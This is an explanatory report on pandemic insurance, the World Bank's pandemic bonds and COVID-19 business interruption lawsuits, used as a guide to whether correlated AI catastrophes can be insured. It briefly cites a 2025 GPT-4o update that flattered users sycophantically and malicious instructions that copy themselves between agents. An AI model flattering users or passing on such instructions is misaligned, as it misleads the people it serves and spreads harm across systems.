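# Pandemic insurance and COVID-19 as a test of whether AI catastrophes can be insured

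## What makes a risk insurable, and the pandemic models of 2006 to 2019

Pandemic insurance is cover against the costs of a widespread outbreak of disease. Ordinary life insurance provides some of it, because it pays whether the holder dies of influenza or a heart attack. Health insurance pays for treatment. Some businesses buy cover for cancelled events, or business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost while a business cannot operate. In 2020 governments closed businesses across much of the world within a few weeks, and owners claimed for losses that most insurers had not meant to cover.

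The episode is relevant again because many companies now build products on the same few foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that a handful of developers sell access to. A fault in one of them could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. Insurers have no loss record for that kind of catastrophe, but they have one for COVID-19, along with the forecasts they made before it.

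### Pooling, and what correlation does to it

An insurer can cover fires that would ruin any one of its customers because only a few customers will have a fire in a given year. Suppose that 10,000 firms each face a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, and a 1-in-200 bad year costs about $12.6 million. Each firm pays $1,000 towards the expected loss, and a further $260 of capital per firm covers the additional claims in the bad year.

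If one event instead hits all 10,000 firms at once, again with a 1% chance each year, each firm's risk is unchanged and the expected total is still $10 million. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so its 1-in-200-year total is $1 billion. To cover that, it needs $99,000 of capital per firm on top of the $1,000 premium, which adds up to the same $100,000 each firm would need to cover its own loss.

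Losses that tend to strike many policyholders at the same time are called correlated losses, and even partial correlation can greatly increase an insurer's losses in a bad year. Suppose nine-tenths of each firm's risk is independent, and the other tenth comes from an event that has a 1% chance of happening each year and hits one firm in ten. The expected total stays at $10 million, but the 1-in-200-year total rises to just under $110 million, more than eight times the figure for fully independent risks. Insurers call the danger that one event will produce claims on many of their policies accumulation risk.

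A risk is insurable, in the sense used here, if private insurers can cover it at a price buyers will pay and with capital the insurers can hold. In the example, the capital changed while the fair price stayed the same.

Hurricanes also cause correlated losses, but only along one coast. Insurers manage those losses by selling policies elsewhere and by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. These methods work badly for a pandemic. The CRO Forum's *Influenza pandemics* (2007), a position paper by the chief risk officers of large insurers, acknowledged that geographical spread helps less in a pandemic because the disease reaches every region.

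### How a pandemic model works

A catastrophe model simulates many possible disasters and estimates how likely losses of each size are. Modelling firms began modelling disease in the mid-2000s, when the avian influenza virus H5N1 was killing people in Asia. In May 2006 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a Californian firm, announced that it had finished an influenza model with more than 1,800 scenarios. Infection Control Today printed the press release as *Risk Management Solutions Estimates a 20 Percent Probability of Next Influenza Pandemic* (2006). RMS released the model commercially in 2007. By then, PropertyCasualty360 reported, the model had nearly 2,000 scenarios for 31 countries, which together made up more than 95% of the world life insurance market.

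The modeller first estimates frequency, the yearly chance that a pandemic starts, and then gives each scenario a pathogen with a particular transmissibility and lethality. In one RMS scenario that Campbell (2018) showed to actuaries, transmissibility was 2 (roughly two new infections from each case) and lethality was 2.5%.

The next step is to model how the disease spreads. *What the 1918 Flu Pandemic Can Teach Today's Insurers*, by AIR Worldwide, a firm whose modelling was also used for the World Bank's pandemic bonds, describes a simulation in which airline flights carry the virus to new regions and countermeasures slow it down. AIR assumed that a vaccine takes about six months to reach people and is 40% to 60% effective depending on age, while doctors can prescribe antivirals at once. Campbell's scenario also had a six-month wait for a vaccine, but assumed that drugs did not work.

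The result is a count of deaths by age and country. The modeller uses it to calculate excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and applies this to the ages and countries of an insurer's customers. Insured people are on average healthier than the general population, so their excess death rate is usually lower. The modeller repeats this for every scenario and weights each by its probability to produce a curve of losses. The loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year is the 1-in-200-year loss, a common yardstick for how much capital an insurer should hold.

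### RMS against Swiss Re

RMS estimated in 2006 that the next influenza pandemic had a one-in-five chance of being worse than that of 1918, which killed 0.67% of the US population. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, built its own model, which gave much lower estimates. *Influenza pandemics* (Jenkins, 2007) reported Swiss Re's estimate that a 1-in-200-year pandemic would cause 1 to 1.5 excess deaths per 1,000 insured lives in most developed countries, and almost 2.5 in South Africa, which had more underlying disease. ThinkAdvisor published country figures, including about 1 per 1,000 for the United States and 0.7 for Canada. Swiss Re also held that a repeat of 1918 would kill far fewer people now, according to Insurance Times' *Swiss Re says modern medicine reduces risk of 1918 event*.

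RMS's estimate implies a death rate at least three times Swiss Re's, even after a generous allowance for healthier policyholders. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, which suggests a yearly chance of about 3%. If one in five kills more than 6.7 people per 1,000, as RMS's estimate implies, such an event has a yearly chance of 0.6%, or about once in 170 years. Swiss Re's figure for a slightly rarer event was at most 1.5 deaths per 1,000. The comparison is rough because RMS derived its one-in-five from the characteristics of possible viruses, so it may be the chance that a virus is more dangerous than that of 1918, without accounting for treatment.

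Much of the disagreement was about which viruses the models should include. Swiss Re simulated many thousands of pandemics from the features of the three in the last century, and Jenkins called the 1918 pandemic exceptional among all those recorded since 1580. RMS argued from virology that worse strains were possible and that H5N1 might supply the genes for one. The historical record was too short to settle the question, because modellers could calibrate against only the last three or four pandemics, as the CRO Forum pointed out.

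Swiss Re and the Forum also differed on medicine. Swiss Re gave great weight to antibiotics, which can now treat the bacterial pneumonia that killed many victims in 1918. The Forum agreed that the 1918 figures needed a substantial cut, but doubted that a vaccine would arrive in time for the first wave.

Two pandemics with the same death toll can also cost a life insurer very different sums, depending on the ages of the people who die. The 1918 virus killed an unusual number of adults between 20 and 45, who make up a larger share of life insurers' customers than of the population. RMS's *Reimagining the 1918 Pandemic* (2018) argued that if the same virus returned, it would be especially dangerous to the middle-aged instead. According to Campbell's slides, this is because the first influenza a person catches shapes their immunity to later ones.

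Other bodies' estimates fell across the whole range. The Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, described two US government scenarios, one with 209,000 American deaths and one with 1.9 million, and reviewed its own model against the milder one. The CRO Forum listed assumptions then in use, ranging from 0.4 to 5 excess deaths per 1,000 insured lives.

### What COVID-19 did to the forecasts

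Early COVID-19 death counts looked closer to Swiss Re's model than to RMS's. Schanz, Eling and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk*, put US excess deaths above 200,000 by September 2020, or about 0.6 per 1,000 people. The usual industry scenario was 1.5 deaths per 1,000, or some 500,000 American deaths, with a loss to US life insurers of about $15 billion, or 3% of their capital. Richter and Wilson (2020), in *Covid-19*, found life claims relatively immaterial in the first months.

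This is a weak test of either model. The counts stop in September 2020 and cover the whole population, while the dispute and the insurers' costs both depend on deaths among policyholders, including those in 2021. COVID-19 was also not influenza, and a single mild outcome is little evidence against a forecast that gave a terrible one a 20% chance. Life insurers did, however, have capital to spare. A 2007 study cited by Schanz and colleagues estimated that a pandemic on the scale of 1918, with 1.9 million American deaths, would cost US life insurers about a quarter of their surplus and cause few insolvencies.

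The unexpected losses came from lost income, although modellers had given the economy some attention. In *São Paolo Virus Pandemic*, Chang (2014) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies presented an invented influenza that infected 43% of the world. In the standard case it killed 19 million people and cost $7 trillion in output. With a failed vaccine and a poor government response, the figures rose to 25 million deaths and $23 trillion. The damage came mainly from absent workers, who were ill, caring for relatives or afraid. The presentation estimated life, accident and health claims at $191.9 billion. It also listed business interruption where a public health act stops a restaurant from trading, but gave no sum for it.

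In 2007, the CRO Forum wrote that closures ordered by civil authorities might make some claims payable, and that governments might even ban people from going to work. But it still expected property and casualty insurance, the branch that covers businesses, to add little to the total.

Schanz and colleagues attribute the omission to a lack of data on national lockdowns. Epidemiologists have long records of deaths from disease, but the cost of a lockdown depends on when officials impose it, which businesses they close and when they lift it. Insurance might also change those decisions. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear the loss, and Richter and Wilson describe an external form of it, in which a government closes businesses more readily if private insurers will pay. As a smaller example, they note that Wimbledon, which had cancellation cover, cancelled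 its 2020 tennis championships, while the French Open, which had none, postponed its tournament.

RMS, now part of Moody's, has since rebuilt its model. Sawhney's *Building a new frontier in pandemic risk modeling post COVID-19* describes separate treatment of coronaviruses, immunity that wanes, and restrictions that tighten as simulated hospital admissions rise. The model now includes lockdowns because they reduce deaths, but it still serves life and health insurers and does not estimate the revenue a closed restaurant loses.

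### Berliner's nine criteria, applied twice

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner proposed nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society. The Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies, has applied these tests to pandemics and to generative AI. The AI assessment appears in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen contributed to both assessments.

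| Criterion | Pandemic business interruption (Schanz and colleagues) | Generative AI (Jia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, independent losses | Fails: governments choose closures, and losses strike together | Hard to judge while systematic checks of AI output are lacking |
| Maximum possible loss | Unmanageable; could ruin the pool | A leading problem: faulty code could cause massive disruption |
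| Average loss | Very hard to keep moderate | A leading problem: fines and misinformation can be costly |
| Number of exposures, or loss frequency | Too few independent policyholders | Little data and varied uses; enough losses likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Limits insurability: the most exposed buy, then take less care | A leading problem: insurers struggle to verify how clients manage AI |
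| Premiums | Not economically viable | Uncertainty may price out smaller firms |
| Cover limits | Complex, since no physical damage marks the event | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | In the public interest; compulsory cover could cause trouble | Harmful or biased content may offend social norms |
| Legal restrictions | The state might rewrite the rules in a crisis | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

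Schanz and colleagues judged six of the nine barriers insurmountable for pandemic business interruption, but none insurmountable for death or medical costs. Jia and colleagues judged that the criteria AI fails most badly are all actuarial.

The two reports differ in how strictly they apply the test. Schanz and colleagues repeat Berliner's rule that a risk is uninsurable if it fails any one criterion. By that rule generative AI is uninsurable too, but Jia and colleagues conclude that insurers can cover it with specialised products and better risk assessment. They also call their own gradings debatable.

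This is partly because the two reports grade different kinds of risk. The pandemic column covers a single catastrophe, while the AI column covers everything from a chatbot's wrong answer to one customer to a failure across the economy. Insurers may well be able to pool the wrong answers. Schanz and colleagues had already drawn this distinction for cyber risk, where they described small losses as fairly independent and losses from a wide blackout as closely correlated and impossible to measure. If AI risk splits the same way, its catastrophic part shares the worst entries in the pandemic column. AI risk is also harder to observe, because an insurer can see that a client runs a restaurant but often cannot see which model the client uses or what the client lets it do. Audits could fix that, but they would not make the losses independent.

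The 2020 report also compares the $4.5 trillion of world output lost in 2020 with the $1.6 trillion a year that property and casualty insurers collect for all their policies, and the roughly $30 billion they collect for business interruption. At that rate, 150 years of business interruption premiums would equal the output lost in 2020. However, lost output is not the same as firms' insurable losses, as the report acknowledges, and a policy can cap its payout. The Association was also defending its members at a time when politicians were pressing them to pay.

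Industry experts cited in the report expect a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. Spread over that interval, $4.5 trillion comes to between $113 billion and $150 billion a year. That is four or five times what firms now pay for business interruption cover, but less than a tenth of all property and casualty premiums, so premiums could conceivably cover the expected cost. However, the whole industry holds only about $1.6 trillion in capital, too little to pay claims that would all fall due at once, as they do for the 10,000 firms hit by a single event.

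### Where AI losses would correlate

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of foundation-model deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, likens the resulting accumulation risk to terrorism and pandemics and holds that no insurer has yet priced it credibly. (CSIS is less reliable on the Geneva verdict. It gives two different lists of the criteria that AI fails.)

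The 80% is a market share, not a measure of any insurer's exposure. Trout and colleagues themselves say that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of AI agents (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision) rely on the same three providers.

A shared fault need not be dramatic. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic. Unlike restaurants in 2020, AI companies have some fallbacks against such faults. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup model from a rival provider.

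Other causes would affect many providers together. Trout and colleagues list malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, flaws in protocols that nearly every agent uses, and a court ruling that widens liability for everyone at once. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the underlying computing. Large numbers of agents may also trigger one another, as trading programs do in a flash crash. A new model can change the risk without any fault. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

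AI catastrophe models lack most of the parts that make up a pandemic model. Trout and colleagues ask for defined events with estimated losses at the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year level, which would supply the frequency and severity. To model spread, they want a map of which models, clouds and tools each agent depends on, and of how agents interact. Today's countermeasures mostly protect single organisations, and "circuit breakers" for whole networks of agents are still a proposal. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study failures among many agents full-time.

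Calibration may be the hardest part of modelling AI catastrophes. Influenza modellers had three or four pandemics to work from. By mid-2026, none of the failures among interacting agents that Trout and colleagues had catalogued had caused a catastrophic loss. The length of task that an agent could finish alone was also doubling about every four months, so past claims quickly become outdated.

They find encouragement in nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers were assessing the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy from very little data, because they employed engineers and inspected plants regularly. This is a fair precedent for learning to assess a risk without many losses. But CSIS notes that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. An insurer of AI would first have to find out where the models are running.

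## The World Bank's pandemic bonds, 2017 to 2020

Insurers that lack the capital to cover one enormous event can raise it from investors, for example by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose some or all of their money to the insured party if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers had already used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes for decades. In June 2017, the World Bank (2017) announced the first transfer of pandemic risk in low-income countries to financial markets.

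### Where the money came from

The 2014 West African Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, and foreign aid arrived slowly. In the first month, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that an effective response would cost $5 million. Its estimate rose to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that, according to *A Good Idea Executed Badly*, a commentary from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, wanted money that could go out before donors had decided what to give.

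The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016. Its "cash window" held donor money that a steering body could spend at its discretion. Its "insurance window" offered up to $425 million over three years, but only for outbreaks that met fixed conditions.

Investors supplied $320 million of this by buying World Bank bonds. Insurance companies promised the other $105 million through swaps, which worked like insurance policies with the same conditions as the bonds. Donors, mainly Australia, Germany and Japan, paid the premiums for the poorest countries. Investors would get their money back if no qualifying pandemic occurred by July 2020. Otherwise, the steering body would divide the money as grants among the affected countries and agencies such as UNICEF.

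The terms below come from the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) and from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a deal record kept by the trade news site Artemis.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Influenza, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, filoviruses such as Ebola, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
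| Yearly premium | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Modelled yearly chance of a payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled yearly expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Largest payout for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

The UK Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021) gives slightly lower coupons, 6.5% and 11.1% above LIBOR, which was then a benchmark rate for loans between banks. Investors oversubscribed the issue by 200%, and the World Bank cut the premiums below the range it had first suggested.

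### The conditions for a payout

The bonds had a parametric trigger, which bases the payout on measured facts about an event, such as a death count, rather than on the loss suffered. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. Sponsors tend to prefer bonds that repay their actual losses, but these carry moral hazard. Investors tend to prefer parametric triggers because they are transparent. With these triggers, the sponsor bears basis risk, which is the chance that the bond pays when there is no loss or fails to pay when there is one.

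The World Bank's prospectus ran to 386 pages, according to *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020). A coronavirus outbreak triggered a payout only if every condition in the next table held at once. The designers settled the terms in private, so the purposes given for the conditions are inferences. Those for the waiting period and the growth rate come from *The future of pandemic financing*, Meenan's commentary for the Centre for Disaster Protection.

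| Condition | Likely purpose | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank | Leave small outbreaks to the cash window | By 26 February 2020, through deaths in China |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | Restrict cover to outbreaks that cross borders | About 27 February, when Iran reported 26 deaths |
| Confirmed cases above 20% of all cases | Avoid paying for suspected cases that turn out to be something else | By 31 March |
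| At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | Let volatile early case counts settle | 23 March |
| Exponential growth of cases in borrowing countries | Pay only while the outbreak is getting worse, and make payouts rarer so that premiums are lower | 31 March, confirmed in mid-April |

Olga Jonas, an economist who worked at the World Bank for more than 30 years, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and convoluted to make a payout less likely. Meenan doubts that the growth condition helped to attract investors. It made the bonds harder to understand, which may have given investors a reason to charge more.

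### No payout for Ebola in Congo

Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, and the outbreaks there had killed almost 2,300 people by 2020. By December 2018, confirmed deaths had passed the level at which Class B investors would lose 30% of their money. By June 2019, with almost 1,400 dead, the potential loss had risen to 60%, or $90 million across the Class B bonds and swaps, according to Artemis.

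The investors lost nothing, because the terms required 20 deaths in a second country and the virus had killed only a few people in Uganda. The Center for Global Development points out that more people may have died there than the authorities recorded. Before the sale, investors had asked whether bodies carried across a border would count, so they at least had seen how much might depend on where people died.

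The cash window, which relied on human judgement, paid $61.4 million towards the Congo outbreaks of the disease that had inspired the scheme. The automatic part of the facility paid nothing towards them.

### COVID-19 and the payout

Under the bonds' terms, the COVID-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China notified the WHO. Deaths in China counted toward a payout because China borrows from the World Bank. By the end of February, the waiting period and the growth rate seemed to be the only conditions still unmet. On 2 March, some bids for Class B bonds were as low as 5 cents on the dollar.

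The 12 weeks ended on 23 March. AIR Worldwide, which had modelled the risk and was also the calculation agent, then tested the growth rate and found that it did not qualify for a payout. Artemis suggested that falling case numbers in China might have held down the total, in which case the decline in China would have delayed money meant for much poorer countries.

AIR's second report, dated 16 April, compared the week from 31 March with the one after it and found that cases were growing fast enough. Almost 150,000 people had died by then. The payout was:

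- Class A bonds: 16.67% of $225 million = $37.5 million
- Class A swaps: 16.67% of $50 million = $8.34 million
- Class B bonds: all $95 million
- Class B swaps: all $55 million
- Total: $195.84 million

Most of Class A could pay out only for influenza, so COVID-19 triggered less than half of the $425 million. According to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page, the insurers' share reached the facility on 24 April and the bondholders' on 15 May. The second payment came more than 19 weeks after the official start of the outbreak. Sixty-four countries received between $1 million and $15 million each, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

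### Was it worth the premium?

Critics and defenders disagree about how late the money was. When the trigger was met, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m* cites this small share in defending the design, which aimed to pay just as the pandemic was getting worse in those countries. Meenan replies that the cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe international crisis were clear much earlier. This seems right. The low case count means the money was less late than the worldwide death toll suggests, but the growth test added weeks of delay and little information.

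The payout was also small. The World Bank planned to spend $160 billion on its COVID-19 response over 15 months, more than 800 times as much. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, compared the scheme to "me insuring my toaster". The Center for Global Development also argued that the bank could easily have borne the risk itself. Premiums came to about $36 million a year for roughly $430 million of cover, and the bank's total disbursements had risen or fallen by more than $430 million in eight of the previous nine years. The bank could also have paid countries early and used the bond money to reimburse itself, but then the bonds would have been insuring the bank rather than the countries.

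Defenders answer that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the facility received $195.84 million. Investors also lost exactly what the contract said they would once its conditions were met. But the facility received more than donors had paid only because a pandemic arrived within the three years. If the swaps carried the same risk as the bonds, the modelled losses in the first table imply an expected payout of about $21 million a year, or $64 million over the full term. Donors therefore paid about two-thirds more than the expected payout. That is not outrageous for a new kind of risk, as Gunther Kraut of Munich Re argued to Alloway, although his company had helped design the deal and had taken on some of the swaps. Even with a pandemic, Meenan writes, the trigger might easily have failed if the case reports had been slightly different.

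The World Bank had planned a second issue for 2020. It cancelled the plan in a one-line notice on its website and declined to tell Alloway why. Criticism was presumably one reason, and price may have been another. Investors like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes do not usually move the stock market, but in 2020 the pandemic caused losses on both their shares and their pandemic bonds. Alloway thought the bank would probably have had to offer higher coupons. A fund manager at Plenum Investments, which had bought some of the first bonds, said the firm would probably have invested again if the new bonds had excluded COVID-19.

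### What a catastrophe bond for AI would need

Two groups have proposed catastrophe bonds for AI. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes using them to cover harm from the unpredictable behaviour of present-day systems. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an essay published by AI Frontiers, proposes them for larger disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid. Under Reti and Weil's scheme, a developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, and a separate legal entity would hold the investors' money and release it to pay for the damage if a defined catastrophe occurred. The coupon would include a surcharge that rises if independent assessors judge the developer's safety practices to be poor. In this respect the scheme improves on the World Bank's, because the party paying for the cover can also reduce the risk.

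Nobody appears to have issued such a bond. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger. An outage at a model provider, or its decision to withdraw a faulty model, may have little relation to insurers' losses. Leung and colleagues contrast this with hurricanes and pandemics, whose severity can be measured. But the pandemic bonds paid nothing for the Congo outbreak even though there was an official death count, which suggests that measurement is not enough.

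Parametric triggers work best when instruments record the relevant fact immediately. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance facility announced its payment within hours, because the payout depended on the earthquake's magnitude. The closest equivalent in computing is an outage. The insurer AIG launched parametric cover for cloud outages in August 2026 (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). Brittany Baker of CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, told Artemis that outages were the only clear use she saw for a parametric trigger in cyber bonds.

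But an AI model can do a lot of harm while it is online. GPT-4o stayed available during the week it was too agreeable, so insurance triggered by an outage would have paid nothing. Parametric triggers can also fail to match losses when there is an outage. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, in which a faulty security update crashed computers around the world, as an example.

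Other triggers have different faults. Leung and colleagues list a model's rollback or suspension as a possible trigger, but the developer often makes that decision, so a developer that sponsored the bond could affect its own payout. The World Bank, by contrast, did not control the WHO's death counts. Reti and Weil consider court-awarded damages, which would be accurate but slow, and total AI losses across the industry, which would avoid arguments over blame but weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. They suggest combining methods, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who is liable. Victims would still have to wait for the court, and delay was a main complaint about the pandemic bonds.

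### Collateral, price and private knowledge

Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because investors put up the maximum payout in advance. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Full collateral is wasteful for independent risks. The 10,000 firms in the earlier example could pool their risks with about $12.6 million, but bonds covering every firm in full would tie up $1 billion. But if one event can hit all the firms, an insurer needs the $1 billion too. Full collateral is therefore a much smaller disadvantage for the catastrophes that an AI bond would cover.

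The extra return that investors charge for uncertainty is harder to avoid. Reti and Weil assume a yearly expected loss of 2% and a coupon of 10% to 14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. The World Bank paid less than twice the modelled loss on both classes of its bonds. The 2% is a guess, and according to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), modellers can calibrate such figures only against analogues like cloud outages.

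Reti and Weil calculate that if five developers each paid $10 million a year, the premiums would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is about the size of the World Bank's insurance window, and at most 0.5% of the $100 billion in direct damage in Trout and colleagues' example of an AI catastrophe. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Developers also know far more about their models than investors do. Investors in the World Bank's bonds could follow the same case counts as the bank, but an AI developer may know of a failed safety test that nobody outside the company has seen. Investors who suspect this will charge more or stay away. Reti and Weil would therefore require developers to publish risk measures and submit to outside audits. Trout and colleagues conclude that a bond cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits, because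 investors would need all of these before they could price it.

Some supporters nevertheless see the price as a benefit in itself. People with scattered knowledge of extreme AI risks would trade on what they knew, and the bond's price would combine their views into a public estimate. Reti and Weil add that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. (Reti runs a startup that quantifies AI risk, according to his profile at AI Frontiers, so he has a commercial interest in such a market.)

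The pandemic bonds give this view some support. Bids for Class B fell from around 50 cents on the dollar to as little as 5 within about a week, six weeks before AIR confirmed the payout. But prices depended more on the contract's terms than on the course of the disease. Class A bids fell by only 20% to 25%, because investors could lose no more than a sixth of their principal to a coronavirus. The price of an AI bond would likewise reflect investors' expectations about its trigger, and might provide little information about other kinds of catastrophe.

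A failed sale would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Investors might refuse to buy because they thought the risk was high, did not understand the trigger, or already owned too many technology shares. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Reti and Weil concede that an AI disaster would probably hurt those shares at the same time as the bondholders lost their money. They suggest that investors could also bet against technology stocks, but someone else would have to take the other side of that bet.

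Investors' nearest exposure to AI catastrophes is through cyber catastrophe bonds. In July 2026 the investment manager Man Group argued that existing ones could withstand the turbulence around Claude Mythos, according to Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*. New ones were scarce, and by early September Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, had seen none that year in the main US format for sales to large institutions. Baker was still describing AI risk at that point as a factor for the future.

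## Business interruption claims after the 2020 lockdowns, and today's AI exclusions

When governments closed businesses in March 2020, few owners had cover designed for a pandemic. Most had ordinary property policies, and thousands went to court over whether these covered a closure in which nothing had burned, flooded or broken.

### The cover businesses held in early 2020

Insurers usually sell business interruption cover as part of a property policy. If a fire guts a restaurant, the insurer pays for the repairs and for the income lost during the "period of restoration", which normally ends when the repairs are finished or should have been. In the standard US wording, the interruption must result from "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. Many policies also include civil authority cover, which pays for income lost when officials block access to the premises, but generally only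 if nearby property has been damaged.

Many of these policies were "all-risk", meaning they covered every cause of loss they did not exclude. This had made viruses a concern since 2003, when SARS emptied hotels in Asia and at least one hotel group collected millions of dollars for lost business. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for US insurers, issued an exclusion for loss caused by any virus or bacterium that can make people ill. ISO told state regulators that property policies had not paid for such losses, but that policyholders might try to claim for them in a pandemic. The law firm Bradley (2025), citing a North Carolina ruling, reports that 82.83% of business insurance policies had virus exclusions.

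Businesses could buy pandemic cover separately, but few did. In 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the modelling firm Metabiota launched PathogenRX, a policy for income lost in an outbreak without physical damage. They aimed it at businesses such as hotels and airlines, but had found almost no buyers when COVID-19 arrived. Factory Mutual, which insures large companies' property, offered an extension for communicable disease, often capped at $1 million. Event organisers were more willing to buy cover. Wimbledon's organisers reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years and collected about $142 million for the cancelled 2020 tournament.

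### What counts as physical loss

Policyholders argued that a restaurant that cannot seat customers has lost its dining room, even if the room is undamaged. They reasoned that because the wording covers "loss of or damage to" property, "loss" must mean something other than damage, and one dictionary meaning is deprivation. Some also argued that the virus had altered their property. Cato, a clothing retailer with over 1,300 stores, claimed that the virus had turned surfaces into sources of infection and made its shops unusable.

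Insurers replied that physical loss requires a tangible change to the property or its complete removal from the owner. They argued that the word "physical" would add nothing if being unable to use a room were enough. They also pointed to the period of restoration, which would have no clear end for an undamaged dining room that needs no repairs. The federal appeals court in Chicago observed that ordinary cleaning removes the virus from surfaces and that it disintegrates within days anyway.

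Policyholders and insurers both based arguments on the virus exclusion. Policyholders argued that insurers would not have bothered to exclude viruses if a virus could never cause physical loss. The federal appeals court in Boston answered that an exclusion matters only if the policy would otherwise cover the loss, so leaving one out does not create cover.

### How US courts ruled

The University of Pennsylvania's Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker had counted just under 2,500 suits by 2023, when the total had levelled off, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers (mostly) successful on COVID-19 business interruption lawsuits*. The law professor Tom Baker, and later Bender (2021) in *Update on Dismissals Without Prejudice*, wrote about the early rulings on the tracker's site. By 29 October 2020, judges had dismissed 24 of 29 suits over policies with a virus exclusion, but only 7 of 16 over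 policies without one. At that point the exclusion seemed likely to decide most cases.

Most courts then accepted the insurers' reading of physical loss, so the exclusion mattered less. JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation* reports that by mid-December 2021 insurers had won over 95% of 570 federal rulings on motions to dismiss and over 76% of 176 state ones. Insurance contracts fall under state law, but a company sued in another state can often move the case to federal court. Insurers had done so in 358 of the 1,099 federal suits that the tracker had found by January 2021. Baker estimated that the tracker was missing as many as 553 state suits beyond the 380 it had found. He thought it included most dismissals but missed some of the suits that went ahead, so its figures may somewhat overstate the insurers' success.

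Insurers did even better on appeal. Foggan and Jankowski (2023), in *Who's on the Hook for Pandemic-Related Business Disruptions?*, list wins for insurers in all eleven numbered federal circuits and in ten state supreme courts. Both are lawyers at a firm that represents insurers, but the list is not in dispute. The federal rulings are less independent than they look because federal judges were often predicting how state courts would read the same standard phrase.

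Vermont was the only exception among state supreme courts at that point. In 2022 its court let the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls continue a suit alleging that infected workers' droplets had damaged surfaces in its shipyards. The judges could not say "beyond doubt" that the allegation was wrong, so they wanted to hear from experts first. Vermont makes it unusually hard to dismiss a suit before evidence is presented, and the court did not decide that the insurers had to pay.

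*The Biggest COVID-19 Business Interruption Rulings Of 2022* (Zigterman, 2023) reports that policyholders also won in appeals courts in Louisiana, Pennsylvania and California that year. The supreme courts of all three states later ruled for insurers, Louisiana's in 2023 and Pennsylvania's and California's in 2024.

### The two North Carolina cases

In December 2024, North Carolina's supreme court decided two cases on the same day that show how much one exclusion could affect whether an insurer had to pay. *Companion Case Briefs* (Campbell, 2025) compares them. In *North State Deli*, sixteen restaurants and bars had all-risk policies from Cincinnati Insurance with no virus exclusion. The court found both sides' readings of "direct physical loss" reasonable. Under a long-standing rule, courts read ambiguous policy terms against the insurer that wrote them, so the restaurants and bars won.

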